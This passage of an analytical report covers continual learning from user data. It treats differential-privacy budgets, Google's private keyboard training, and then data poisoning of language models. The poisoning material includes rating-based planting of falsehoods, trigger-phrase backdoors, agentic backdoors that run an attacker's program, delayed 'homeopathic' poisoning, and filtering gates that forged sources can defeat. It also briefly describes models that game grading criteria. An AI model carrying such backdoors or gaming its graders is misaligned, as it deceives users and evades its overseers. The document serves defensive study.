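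*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proved a related limit for predictions in general. Including an example in the training data can raise a private algorithm's chance of predicting that example's own label by at most $e^\varepsilon-1+\delta$, which is about 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) did not assume any privacy method. They proved that, for several simple classification tasks, an algorithm can be accurate with few examples only if it memorises a lot of information about them, and that this amount falls as the number of examples grows. Those tasks are far simpler than language, but the results count against the hope that a better algorithm will learn a lot from one customer and reveal little about her.

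### Adding up repeated updates

The arithmetic so far covers one update, but an attacker can save every version, so the guarantee has to hold for all the releases taken together. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) makes the same point for a system that keeps producing text.

Suppose a provider updates its model every week at ε = 0.1, and the chemist's conversations enter every update. By simple addition, her total after a year is 52 × 0.1 = 5.2. A tighter rule exists because the privacy losses of separate updates rarely all reach their worst value together. For $k$ updates, and an extra allowance $\delta'$ on top of the δ of each update, the total is

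$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With $\delta'$ at one in a million, the two terms are 3.8 and 0.5, for a total of about 4.3. The guarantee then no longer sets a useful limit for the fact answered correctly 4 per cent of the time, and it lets the chance of a correct answer on the four-digit code rise from 0.01 to about 0.8 per cent. At Cursor's fastest pace, there are 1,752 updates in a year, and the tighter rule gives a total of about 40, which offers no practical protection.

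The most effective remedy is to use each person's data in only one update. *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (2026), which trains a series of private adapters, proves that the entire sequence then has the same ε and δ as a single update. The chemist's data reaches later versions only through weights that already contain the noise, so further training on those weights does not increase her exposure. The proof covers individual records, so it does not extend to a person who supplies records to several updates.

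A provider that follows this rule has to ignore most of what its regular customers do, and it can't replay their old conversations in later updates to prevent forgetting. It could instead replay text that the private model generated, as Marek and colleagues did with an ordinary model, without reducing privacy any further.

The provider can also arrange the noise more efficiently. After 1,024 updates, a model's weights are the starting weights plus the sum of 1,024 changes. If each change has its own dose of noise, the doses partly cancel and add up to 32 times a single dose. Tree-structured noise instead adds one dose to the total of each block of updates. With eight updates, the blocks are the eight single updates, the four pairs, the two groups of four and the complete set. To publish the model after update 7, the program adds the noisy totals for updates 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to the starting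 weights, so the result contains three doses. A person who took part in update 6 affects four blocks: 6, 5 to 6, 5 to 8 and 1 to 8.

With 1,024 updates, each person affects 11 blocks, and the program uses at most ten of them for any version. Covering all 11 blocks requires making each dose of noise about 3.3 times larger, so the total is at most 10.5 times the original dose, a third of the noise for the same privacy. Google researchers have since moved to a newer scheme, which *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) recommends over tree aggregation.

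### Google's phone keyboard

The largest public example of such training is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, whose small language models suggest the next word and correct typing. Gboard began using federated learning in 2017 and gained its first formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In the early system, phones sent Google only changes to the weights, but that did not keep the text private. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words with high accuracy and could often rebuild whole sentences.

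*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google had launched more than twenty models trained with clipping and tree-structured noise. The usual privacy calculations assume that the provider picks participants at random, which Google can't do because phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection. Tree-structured noise doesn't require random selection. To limit how often each phone took part, a timer kept it out for two to six days after each participation, so most models used any one phone in no more than five rounds.

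Training with differential privacy had little effect on the models' ability. In live tests of next-word prediction in American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the share of suggestions that people accepted changed by between −0.39 and +0.19 per cent compared with earlier models trained without it. First training the models on public web text reduced the private training needed by about 1,000 rounds.

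For the seven models that re-rank candidate words, ε ranged from 5.1 to 9.6, with δ at one in ten billion. These guarantees are weak, since at ε = 9 the inequality would let the probability of a four-digit code rise from 0.01 to about 80 per cent. Real leakage is probably far lower. A patient record that Zhao's team copied 64 times had a total ε of 512, yet the model was no more likely to reproduce the drug name than one that had never trained on the record. In *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018), an image classifier trained at ε = 20 could not memorise random labels, although it learned real ones with only a small loss. Both results come from particular tests, whereas the formal bound holds for every attack.

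*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard language model in production that had trained on user data had done so with differential privacy. Google also tried to reduce the amount of user data it needed. It had large models write artificial phone conversations without access to anyone's messages. Small models pretrained on this text predicted the next word 22.8 per cent better, in relative terms, than those pretrained on ordinary web text. Private training on real typing still improved them significantly, and Xu and Zhang call it critical for launching them. To pass some of the benefit to larger models, Google trains a small model privately on user data and uses it to give more weight to the artificial examples that most resemble real typing. A large model then learns from the weighted examples.

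In September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues described a new system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it, inside protected hardware. Because the system has all the data before training starts, it can spread participation evenly across phones. An English model needed 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, or 32.5 million slots in total. Since 11.8 million phones had uploaded data, none had to take part more than three times. Under the old system, some could have taken part eight times.

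In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast and corrected as many words with the new model as with the previous one. The privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215, measured in zCDP, a unit Google uses that is easy to add up over many rounds. With δ at one in ten billion, a standard conversion gives a drop in ε from about 8.3 to 4.7.

The keyboard shows that private training can work in a product with millions of users, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. The largest model that Daly's team has trained this way has 10 million weights, compared with 8 billion for a small open chatbot. A keyboard also mostly needs to learn what many people type, which survives the noise, and isn't expected to learn a fact from one person.

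### Hiding whether someone took part

Some people need to keep secret that they used the service at all, such as the patient in *Timing is Everything*, whose conversations entered and left the training data as an illness began and ended. Ordinary privacy proofs for repeated updates compare two streams of data that differ at a single place, but if a person stays away, everyone after them moves up one place. If a provider trained on groups of 100 contributions and contributor 37 had never signed up, contribution 101 would fall into the first group, 201 into the second, and so on, changing every group.

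*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, ICML 2026) solves this with waiting groups of random size. Each group contains between $U$ and $2U$ contributions, and the program releases it at a random time. With suitable randomness, adding or removing one contribution changes at most two neighbouring groups. The program then clips each contribution, averages the group and adds tree-structured noise. The guarantee covers every released version and the release times, even if an attacker chooses later contributions after studying earlier versions.

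The cost is delay. If $\varepsilon_b$ and $\delta_b$ are the parts of the budget that the provider spends on the waiting groups, $U$ grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_b}\ln\frac{1}{\delta_b}$$

Suppose the total ε is 1 and the provider allocates half to waiting and half to training. One person can affect two groups, so the training noise has to protect each group at ε = 0.25. With $\delta_b$ at one in a million, $U$ is about 28 times a constant. If the provider wants the waiting to give ten times more protection, the groups become ten times larger, and contributions wait roughly ten times longer before the model learns from them. The delay matters little for a chatbot with millions of users, but a specialised service with a few hundred might fall weeks behind.

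The guarantee covers one contribution. If a person makes $k$ contributions, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ grows too, so the provider would still have to limit how often each regular user's data enters the stream.

### Secrets that many people share

All of these calculations assume that removing a person's messages also removes their secrets from the data. Brown and her colleagues argue that this is false for language, because people repeat what others tell them. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob mentions it to Charlie, a provider could remove everything Alice ever wrote, or even every conversation she took part in, and the news would still be in the training data. In one of their real examples, an employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. A guarantee that covers only contributors would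 not have protected her, because she had contributed no data.

The protection also shrinks as more people discuss the same thing. Over 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies, for more than a year before they published. At ε = 0.1 per person, the total for 300 people is 30, which is too high to give any meaningful protection. The drug company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the chemist and 24 colleagues all ask the assistant about her manufacturing route, the guarantee allows the model to learn it as well as it could learn a workshop's new address from 25 pump owners, because the guarantee depends on the number of people and not on whether the information is secret.

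The provider could count the whole company as one user, which would hide the route however many employees discussed it. But then 5,000 employees together could teach the model no more than one person could, and at ε = 0.1 the model could learn a fact only if it appeared in conversations from at least 25 companies. The company would also have to keep the route out of its suppliers' and consultants' conversations, because those count as separate users.

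Brown and her colleagues accept that training with differential privacy protects people better than training without it, but they recommend training shared models only on text that its writers intended for the public. They would fine-tune on private data only where the resulting model serves the user who supplied the data. In a service with many customers, that means a separate adapter for the chemist or her project team.

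## How a few users can change the model for everyone

Shared weights can pass the chemist's route to her rivals and their falsehoods to her. Keeping her data in her own adapter prevents both. If the provider trains on what users write or how they rate answers, someone who wants to mislead a model's other users may need only an ordinary account. Researchers call data supplied for this purpose poisoned.

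### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Tay was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours after the launch. That Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a vulnerability (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

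Outsiders still don't know how Tay learned. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that first parroted its users and then produced offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, because the chatbot only has to obey a request to repeat a sentence. The other posts could have come from changed weights, from a store of users' phrases, or from the conversation in progress. Tay is therefore weak evidence about how easily strangers can change a chatbot's weights, though it is good evidence that they will organise to corrupt one on its first day.

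### Poisoning through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one person with an ordinary account can change what a model tells everyone else. The users whose ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people acted in good faith, but this attacker rates answers dishonestly. The attacker can type prompts and press thumbs up or thumbs down, but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data. These limits seem to restrict the attacker a lot, because a rating can only strengthen or weaken something the model has already said.

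The attacker gets past it by wording requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes an accurate one, then approving the false answers and disapproving the accurate ones. The attacker needs both kinds of answer because users can't rate a falsehood that the model never writes, and training can add little to one that it always writes. This step also works on capable models. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, the two 7-billion-weight models that the researchers went on to train, gave it 47 and 68 per cent of the time respectively.

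In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from a simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers planted an invented animal, false financial news such as a sudden fall in share prices, and a coding habit that switches off a security check when a program connects to a server. They then questioned the model without using the attacker's wording.

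| What the attacker planted | Planted answer chosen from two options | Planted answer written in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | Only after far more poisoned ratings |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Only after far more poisoned ratings |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The researchers also put false answers, already rated, straight into the training data, which removed the need to coax them out of the model. After this training, the model chose the falsehoods 97 per cent of the time and wrote them in 93 per cent of open answers. Having to coax out the false answers therefore protects free-form answers much better than multiple choice, because a two-option test supplies the false claim and the model only has to prefer it. In free-form tests without the inserted answers, the model went back to its earlier answers even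 when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it wrote the planted content 16 per cent of the time. A workshop poster on *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11 per cent for invented animals and 8 per cent for false news at large volumes.

Insecure code was easier to plant than the invented animal, probably because the model could already write it. Training only had to make insecure code more likely than secure code, whereas the invented animal required new knowledge. A drug company's rival would probably find it similarly hard to make a shared model bring up an invented claim about a compound. Changing which of two familiar pieces of advice the model favors, such as running or skipping a certain safety test, looks more achievable.

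The 2026 version of the paper still trains no model larger than 7 billion weights, and uses GPT-5 only to check that the wording works. A dataset stood in for ordinary users, and a commercial provider may filter ratings in ways that the researchers couldn't test. The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the reported effect was 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. This is much smaller than the effect with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

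### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Honest users' ratings may not drown out a liar's. When Hillel's team varied the mix of ordinary and malicious ratings for the false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings. With 10,000 ordinary ratings and 100 malicious ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time.

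Honest ratings are also scarce. If users rate answers as rarely as Meta's users left hearts, about once per thousand messages, collecting 10,000 honest ratings would take about ten million messages. One person could then match the experiment's mixture by rating a hundred answers dishonestly.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor. A hundred documents did not install the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.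 The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

The way updates interfere with one another suggests why. A training step changes the answer to another question in proportion to the overlap between the two questions' keys. Suppose each poisoned example pushes the target answer one unit in the attacker's direction, so that 100 of them push it 100 units. Ordinary examples are about other things. If each moves the target answer by 0.05 units, up as often as down, 10,000 of them typically add up to

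$$0.05\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=5\ \text{units}$$

Hillel and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their ratings. Only ordinary data about the same question strongly counteract a lie, and few users supply any. A lie about a popular subject should therefore be harder to plant than one about a niche product or a phrase that nobody else uses.

Further clean training weakens a backdoor. In Souly's experiments, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. On a service that keeps learning, an attacker could offset this by continuing to contribute poisoned examples. Spreading them across training steps may help the attacker, since Souly's models needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many arrived in the same step.

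Two later studies tested more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to train the resulting models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. On 92.7 per cent of requests containing the trigger, the model with 4 billion weights issued a command to download and run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion, although all three were trained on the same amount of text. Pretraining poison can therefore survive the later stages of training at these sizes, which Souly's team had left open.

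The attack still sometimes worked at a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, about as much text as Souly's 250 documents.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to take a harmful action alongside each legitimate one. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore barely depends on the amount of clean data, but it varies with the behaviour and the kind of training.

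In all three studies the attacker wrote the training text, which gives more power over a model than a thumbs-up button does. A provider gives outsiders some of that power when it trains on users' own messages or on public data. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and as a result users could bypass the model's safety rules in 2025.

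### Why the usual checks miss it

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and poisoned data changes the answers to very few of them. If a false claim changes the answer to one question in 10,000, the average moves by a hundredth of a percentage point. A backdoor moves it even less, because the trigger never appears in the test. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5 per cent on general tests with the poison and 58.3 without it. Hillel's model scored 63.2 per cent before the researchers put falsehoods into its training data and 62.9 afterwards. The second comparison used a shortened exam of about 100 questions, which could miss a loss of a few points, but a longer exam on the same subjects would miss the planted claims just as easily.

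Testing the suspicious data separately can fail too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes poisoned data that has almost no effect until a developer adds clean data to it. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 ordinary lists added, written for users with other names or no name, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of general questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

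A small model explains the effect. Let $a$ be how strongly the model links German to the task of continuing lists, and $b$ how strongly it links German to the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so it only requires that

$$a+b=1$$

Many splits satisfy this, and training tends to settle on one that puts most of the weight on the task, which leaves $b$ small. A general question that mentions Michael involves the name but not the task, so the model answers in English. Clean lists involve the task but not the name, and they have no link to German, so they force $a$ towards 0 and $b$ towards 1.

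The effect also occurred with visibly bad behaviour. Clarke's team took examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each paired with an instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to 6.7 per cent of general questions that came with the same instruction, about as often as before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. With a normal instruction, the rate did not rise in either case.

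The trigger had to appear in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones, and the clean data worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned data in task and format. The attack also needed a minimum amount of poisoned data. In a version of the experiment that used archaic bird names, 600 poisoned examples made a small Gemma model adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 77 per cent of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same amount of training overall, it did so in 8 per cent.

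A live service easily meets the conditions because other customers' ordinary requests supply the clean data. A provider that tests one user's contributions by training on them alone could find nothing wrong, then install a backdoor by adding them to the pooled training data.

Clean data also help an attacker hide a backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in Pallakonda's experiments, most models with a working backdoor also misbehaved on ordinary requests, where a tester would notice.

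### Poisoning a single session

Some designs train a small adapter on the user's messages during a conversation and discard it at the end. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this learning weakens a model's refusals. For each of 100 harmful goals, the researchers prepared twelve messages that began harmlessly and escalated to the harmful request. After each of the first eleven, the service took one training step on that message's text. The researchers compared these sessions with others that received the same messages but kept the weights frozen.

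Across four open models, learning increased the share of harmful requests that the model carried out, with an average rise of 13 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share rose from 15 to 31 per cent. When the attacker could sample ten answers and use the most harmful one, the average rise was 22 points. Conversation alone had already worked on more than half of the goals with Qwen3-8B, so learning made an existing weakness worse.

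Most of the increase came from training on the content of the messages. It disappeared when the service answered the same messages but trained on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same subject. A filter that screened incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request.

When an adapter is confined to one session, an attacker can still get an answer that the model should have refused, but the adapter is then discarded and doesn't affect other users' requests. Its effect was also mostly limited to the request from its own session. With the conversation removed and only the adapter left, Qwen3-8B carried out that request 8 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for the model without the adapter. With the adapter, it carried out the other 99 requests 2.1 per cent of the time.

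One such adapter would probably do little harm if it leaked into other sessions. The experiment can't show what would happen if a provider merged what the model learned from many attackers' sessions into its shared weights, where poisoned examples could accumulate. An adapter shared by a whole company falls between these two cases, because a hostile employee could affect 5,000 colleagues but no other customer.

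### When repeated attacks can be contained

A model that learns continually gives an attacker many chances. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when an operator can guarantee that a model still converges on the right answer. Their operator trains on each new dataset but penalises movement away from the previous weights:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\Big\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|_{H_t}^2\Big\}$$

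Here $L_t$ is the loss on dataset $t$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty applies to each direction of change. The attacker poisons $K$ of the $T$ datasets, and a budget $M$ limits the average squared size of the changes to each one.

| Datasets the attacker poisons | Budget for each attack | Push | Can the operator guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all of them | Limited | Consistently one way | No |
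| A fixed share of all of them | Unlimited | Any | No |
| A fixed number, however long training runs | Unlimited | Any | Yes, by detecting and discarding them |
| A fixed share of all of them | Limited | Random, averaging zero | Yes |

"Limited" means that $M$ grows more slowly than $T$. To see where the pattern comes from, suppose each dataset supplies one number whose true value is zero, and the model stores the average of all $T$ numbers.

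If an attacker shifts $K$ of the $T$ datasets by $s$, the average is wrong by $Ks/T$. If the attacker poisons a tenth of the datasets, the error stays at $s/10$ however long training continues. If the attacker poisons only ten in total, the error is $10s/T$, which falls from $s/10$ after 100 datasets to $s/1{,}000$ after 10,000. But an attacker with no limit on $s$ can make it large enough to cancel that decline, so the operator has to find the poisoned datasets and discard them. If the attacker instead adds random noise with variance $M$ to every number, the average has variance $M/T$, which shrinks unless $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

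To detect rare attacks, Hu and Duan compare each weight change with the one before it. When the mismatch is unusually large, they discard both updates, since they can't tell which one was poisoned. They prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

With ten attacks, the bound is 1 after 100 datasets and 0.01 after 10,000. If the attacker poisons a tenth of all datasets, the bound after $T$ datasets is $T/100$, which grows without limit and so no longer guarantees anything.

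A user who submits the same false claim every week falls in the table's first row. Hu and Duan explain that a steady push in one direction looks exactly like a real change in the world. If a tenth of the updates include reports that a certain safety test has become unnecessary, the operator can't tell from the data alone whether the rules have changed or a competitor is lying. With a simple average, the error is the attacker's share of the data multiplied by the size of the push. The operator can reduce the harm by cutting either one, but no amount of further training removes it.

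Hu and Duan also tested image classifiers on 100 datasets, ten of them poisoned. On one image collection, accuracy stayed almost level throughout, while their detection score spiked at every attack. Replaying clean examples from earlier datasets helped when attacks were rare but did worse than the weight penalties when attacks were constant.

The guarantees assume a linear model, one true answer shared by every dataset, and an attacker who alters only the labels. None of these assumptions holds for a language model learning from conversations. The guarantees also concern attackers who want to make the model worse overall. A model could satisfy them and still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves overall accuracy intact.

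## Deciding which user data the model may learn from

A steady stream of false reports can look exactly like a real change in the world, so a provider can't rely on collecting more data to reveal which claims are false. It needs gates, which are checks that a claim must pass before the model trains on it. A gate might check how new the claim is, whether it contradicts what the model has already learned, whether another model or a trusted source supports it, and who sent it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, October 2026) compared most of these criteria on the same data.

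They fed small language models a shuffled stream of one-sentence claims and trained a LoRA adapter on whatever passed the gates. The stream contained:

- 400 true facts about invented people, such as someone's birthplace or the instrument they play, which no model could know in advance;
- lies of the same kind about invented people;
- lies about real facts that the model had answered correctly before training;
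- in later runs, 100 true updates, meaning known facts that had changed in the experiment's imaginary world.

Most runs used 171 lies, half about invented people and half about real facts. A lie about an invented person counted as absorbed if the trained model ranked it first among 12 to 18 possible answers, and a lie about a real fact counted if the model ranked it above the truth. The researchers' main model has 1.5 billion weights, and they repeated the key comparisons on two models with 3 billion. Such small models and short, artificial claims make it easy to see how each gate works, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

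### Novelty

Training on something the model already knows wastes computation, so a natural gate lets through only what surprises it. For a claim that starts with the text $x$ and ends with $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, such as a place name, surprise is

$$s=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Metales and Grabenheinrich let the model learn from a claim if the claim's surprise was above 1 nat. For a single token, this means the model gave the token a probability below 37 per cent.

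*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) used surprise to choose which old examples a model should rehearse while it learns new tasks. Combined with a slowly changing second adapter, this beat earlier methods by up to five points on long sequences of language tasks. But its data came from standard test collections with no planted examples. Metales and Grabenheinrich applied a simplified version of the method to a stream that strangers could write to, and also used surprise to decide which new claims to learn.

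The surprise-driven learner absorbed 84 to 93 per cent of all lies, depending on how many the stream contained. It absorbed 99 to 100 per cent of the lies about known facts, because a lie has high surprise when the model assigns high probability to the truth.

To test whether surprise was the cause, the researchers trained another copy on the same number of claims from each group, chosen at random. Lies made up about a quarter of each copy's training data, matching their share of the stream, but the surprise-driven copy absorbed 99.5 per cent of the lies about known facts, compared with 88.9 per cent for the copy trained on random choices. The surprise rule selects a lie every time it appears, while random choice sometimes skips it.

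Nearly everything in this stream was new to the model, which probably explains why filtering for surprise didn't raise the overall share of lies. In a live product, most of what users type is unsurprising. Suppose 1,000 claims include 800 that the model already predicts, 150 that are new and true, and 50 lies. A filter that keeps only surprising claims drops the 800, which raises the share of lies from 5 per cent to 25 per cent.

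The absorbed lies were less dangerous than these figures suggest. The surprise-driven model stated 98 per cent of the lies about known facts when asked in the claim's own wording. When the researchers reworded the questions, none of the models they tested this way stated more than 37 per cent of those lies. Rewording also made the models less likely to state true facts.

### Contradiction with what the model already knows

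The next gate uses the original model's own answer as a reference. If $\hat y$ is the answer the original model would give and $y$ is the one in the claim, the gap is

$$g=s(y)-s(\hat y)$$

and the gate holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more. Suppose the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 80 per cent as the place where Halden repairs its K60 pump, and "Rotterdam" 0.1 per cent. A message saying that the work has moved to Rotterdam has a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.001)$, or 6.7, so the gate stops it. For an unknown person's profession, the model might give "teacher" 10 per cent and "nurse" 2 per cent. A claim that she is a nurse has a gap of only 1.6.

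The comparison has to use the weights from before the model learned from any user. In a pilot that used the current weights, the gate held back 46 per cent of true claims because the adapter had become overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

With the original weights, the gate stopped 76 per cent of lies about known facts, but also 27 per cent of true new facts. Even with no other check, it cut the share of the lies that the model absorbed from nearly all to 24 per cent. A stricter threshold of 4 stopped 92 per cent of the lies and 42 per cent of the true new facts.

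The gate does nothing against lies about invented people, since the model has no earlier answer for them to contradict. It also can't distinguish lies from corrections. If Halden really did move the K60 to Rotterdam, the true announcement would have the same gap of 6.7 as the lie, because the formula uses only the claim and the old weights, which are the same in both cases. In the experiment, the gate stopped 77 per cent of lies about known facts and 75 per cent of true updates. When one lie and one true update were picked at random, the lie had the larger gap 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

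The model's confidence in its own answer, measured without using the claim, separated lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the gap did. So the gate mostly detects whether the model already has a confident answer on the subject of a claim. This makes it a conservative filter that also protects any mistakes the model learned in pretraining.

An attacker who can run the original model can also compute the gaps and submit only lies that fall below the threshold. About 23 per cent of the lies about known facts fell below it. This attack matters most for providers that build on open-weight models. The gate is still useful because it cut the number of claims that the researchers had to send to a judge by 43 per cent.

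### Judge models

A judge is a second language model that reads a claim, along with a source if there is one, and answers "true" or "false". With a perfect judge, the learner picked up 86 per cent of the new facts and kept 98 per cent of its old knowledge. The surprise-driven learner kept 93 per cent of its old knowledge, because it absorbed lies that overwrote the rest. When the researchers simulated judges that were right 60 to 90 per cent of the time, the share of lies the learner absorbed almost exactly matched the share the judge approved.

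Real judges rarely accepted false claims, but they also rejected many true ones. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that two of these judges accepted.

| Claim | phi4 (14 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
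| True update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update, no source | 4% | 1% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved in much the same way on new facts. It approved about two of roughly 170 lies and rejected about 198 of 390 true claims, almost exactly those without a source. Refusing is sensible, because a judge can't check a claim about a stranger. But these new, undocumented facts are often what a provider most wants from users, since it can't get them anywhere else.

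The rejected updates are harder to justify. The instructions told the judge that any source was correct, but both judges still rejected most updates that came with one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in thirteen models in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference answer to a question with a wrong one and asked the judge only whether a candidate answer matched it. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. Judges often rejected candidates that agreed with the reference because both contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Larger models weren't reliably better, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

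Newer judges may follow sources much more faithfully. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the same tests. An open model with 30 billion weights lost 13.8 points on the science questions when it reasoned before answering and 49.3 when it didn't. A provider with a strong judge could therefore expect to learn more true updates than Metales and Grabenheinrich did. But a judge that accepts whatever the source states gives no protection when the source is false.

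A judge's average accuracy also overstates how much protection it gives. The simulated judges made the same mistake every time they saw the same lie, and a patient attacker would look for lies that a real judge approves. The gates may also miss some of the same lies. The contradiction gate would have stopped 62 per cent of the known-fact lies that the two real judges accepted, compared with 77 per cent of all known-fact lies. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 28 distinct claims, but multiplying the gates' error rates as though they were independent would probably underestimate how many lies get through.

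### Trusted sources

To recover true updates that the contradiction gate had held back, Metales and Grabenheinrich let the model learn a claim anyway if a trusted source stated the same thing. The following results come from tests in which a simulated judge was right 90 per cent of the time and sources were available for half of the claims.

| Gates | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
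|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Judge and contradiction | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| Judge, contradiction and source route | 62% | 72% | 24 |

With phi4 as the judge, the route raised the share of updates learned from 7 to 47 per cent, and lies fell to 9 per 1,000. No lie entered through the route in any of these runs, but that was because the design assumed that no attacker could produce a matching source.

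The researchers then dropped the assumption that attackers had planted no sources. When attackers had planted sources for 10 per cent of the lies about known facts, the rate rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 learned claims. At 30 per cent it reached 65, higher than the 41 allowed by the judge alone in the same runs. The source route only checks that two texts agree, and the attacker had written both. The drug company's rival, for example, might put up a plausible web page saying that a safety test is no longer required and then repeat the claim to the chatbot.

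Honest sources can also mislead if they are out of date. When 30 per cent of the updates with sources had a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 per cent. Even with the source route, about 180 claims per run were left waiting for human review, and the researchers did not measure the cost of that review.

Checking a claim against sources can work if whoever made the claim can't influence them, which makes an employer's own policy system a good source and the open web a poor one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of where all training data came from, which would at least let a provider see that a claim and its source appeared on the same day.

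### Agreement among users

If a claim has no source, a provider could wait until enough people report the same thing, such as 25 pump owners saying that repairs have moved to Rotterdam. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping such claims in an erasable store and training on them only after enough independent confirmations, counting copies of one report once. They haven't tested this, and it is hard to tell 25 independent people from one person with 25 accounts.

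Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is a working example of such a gate. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The system models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

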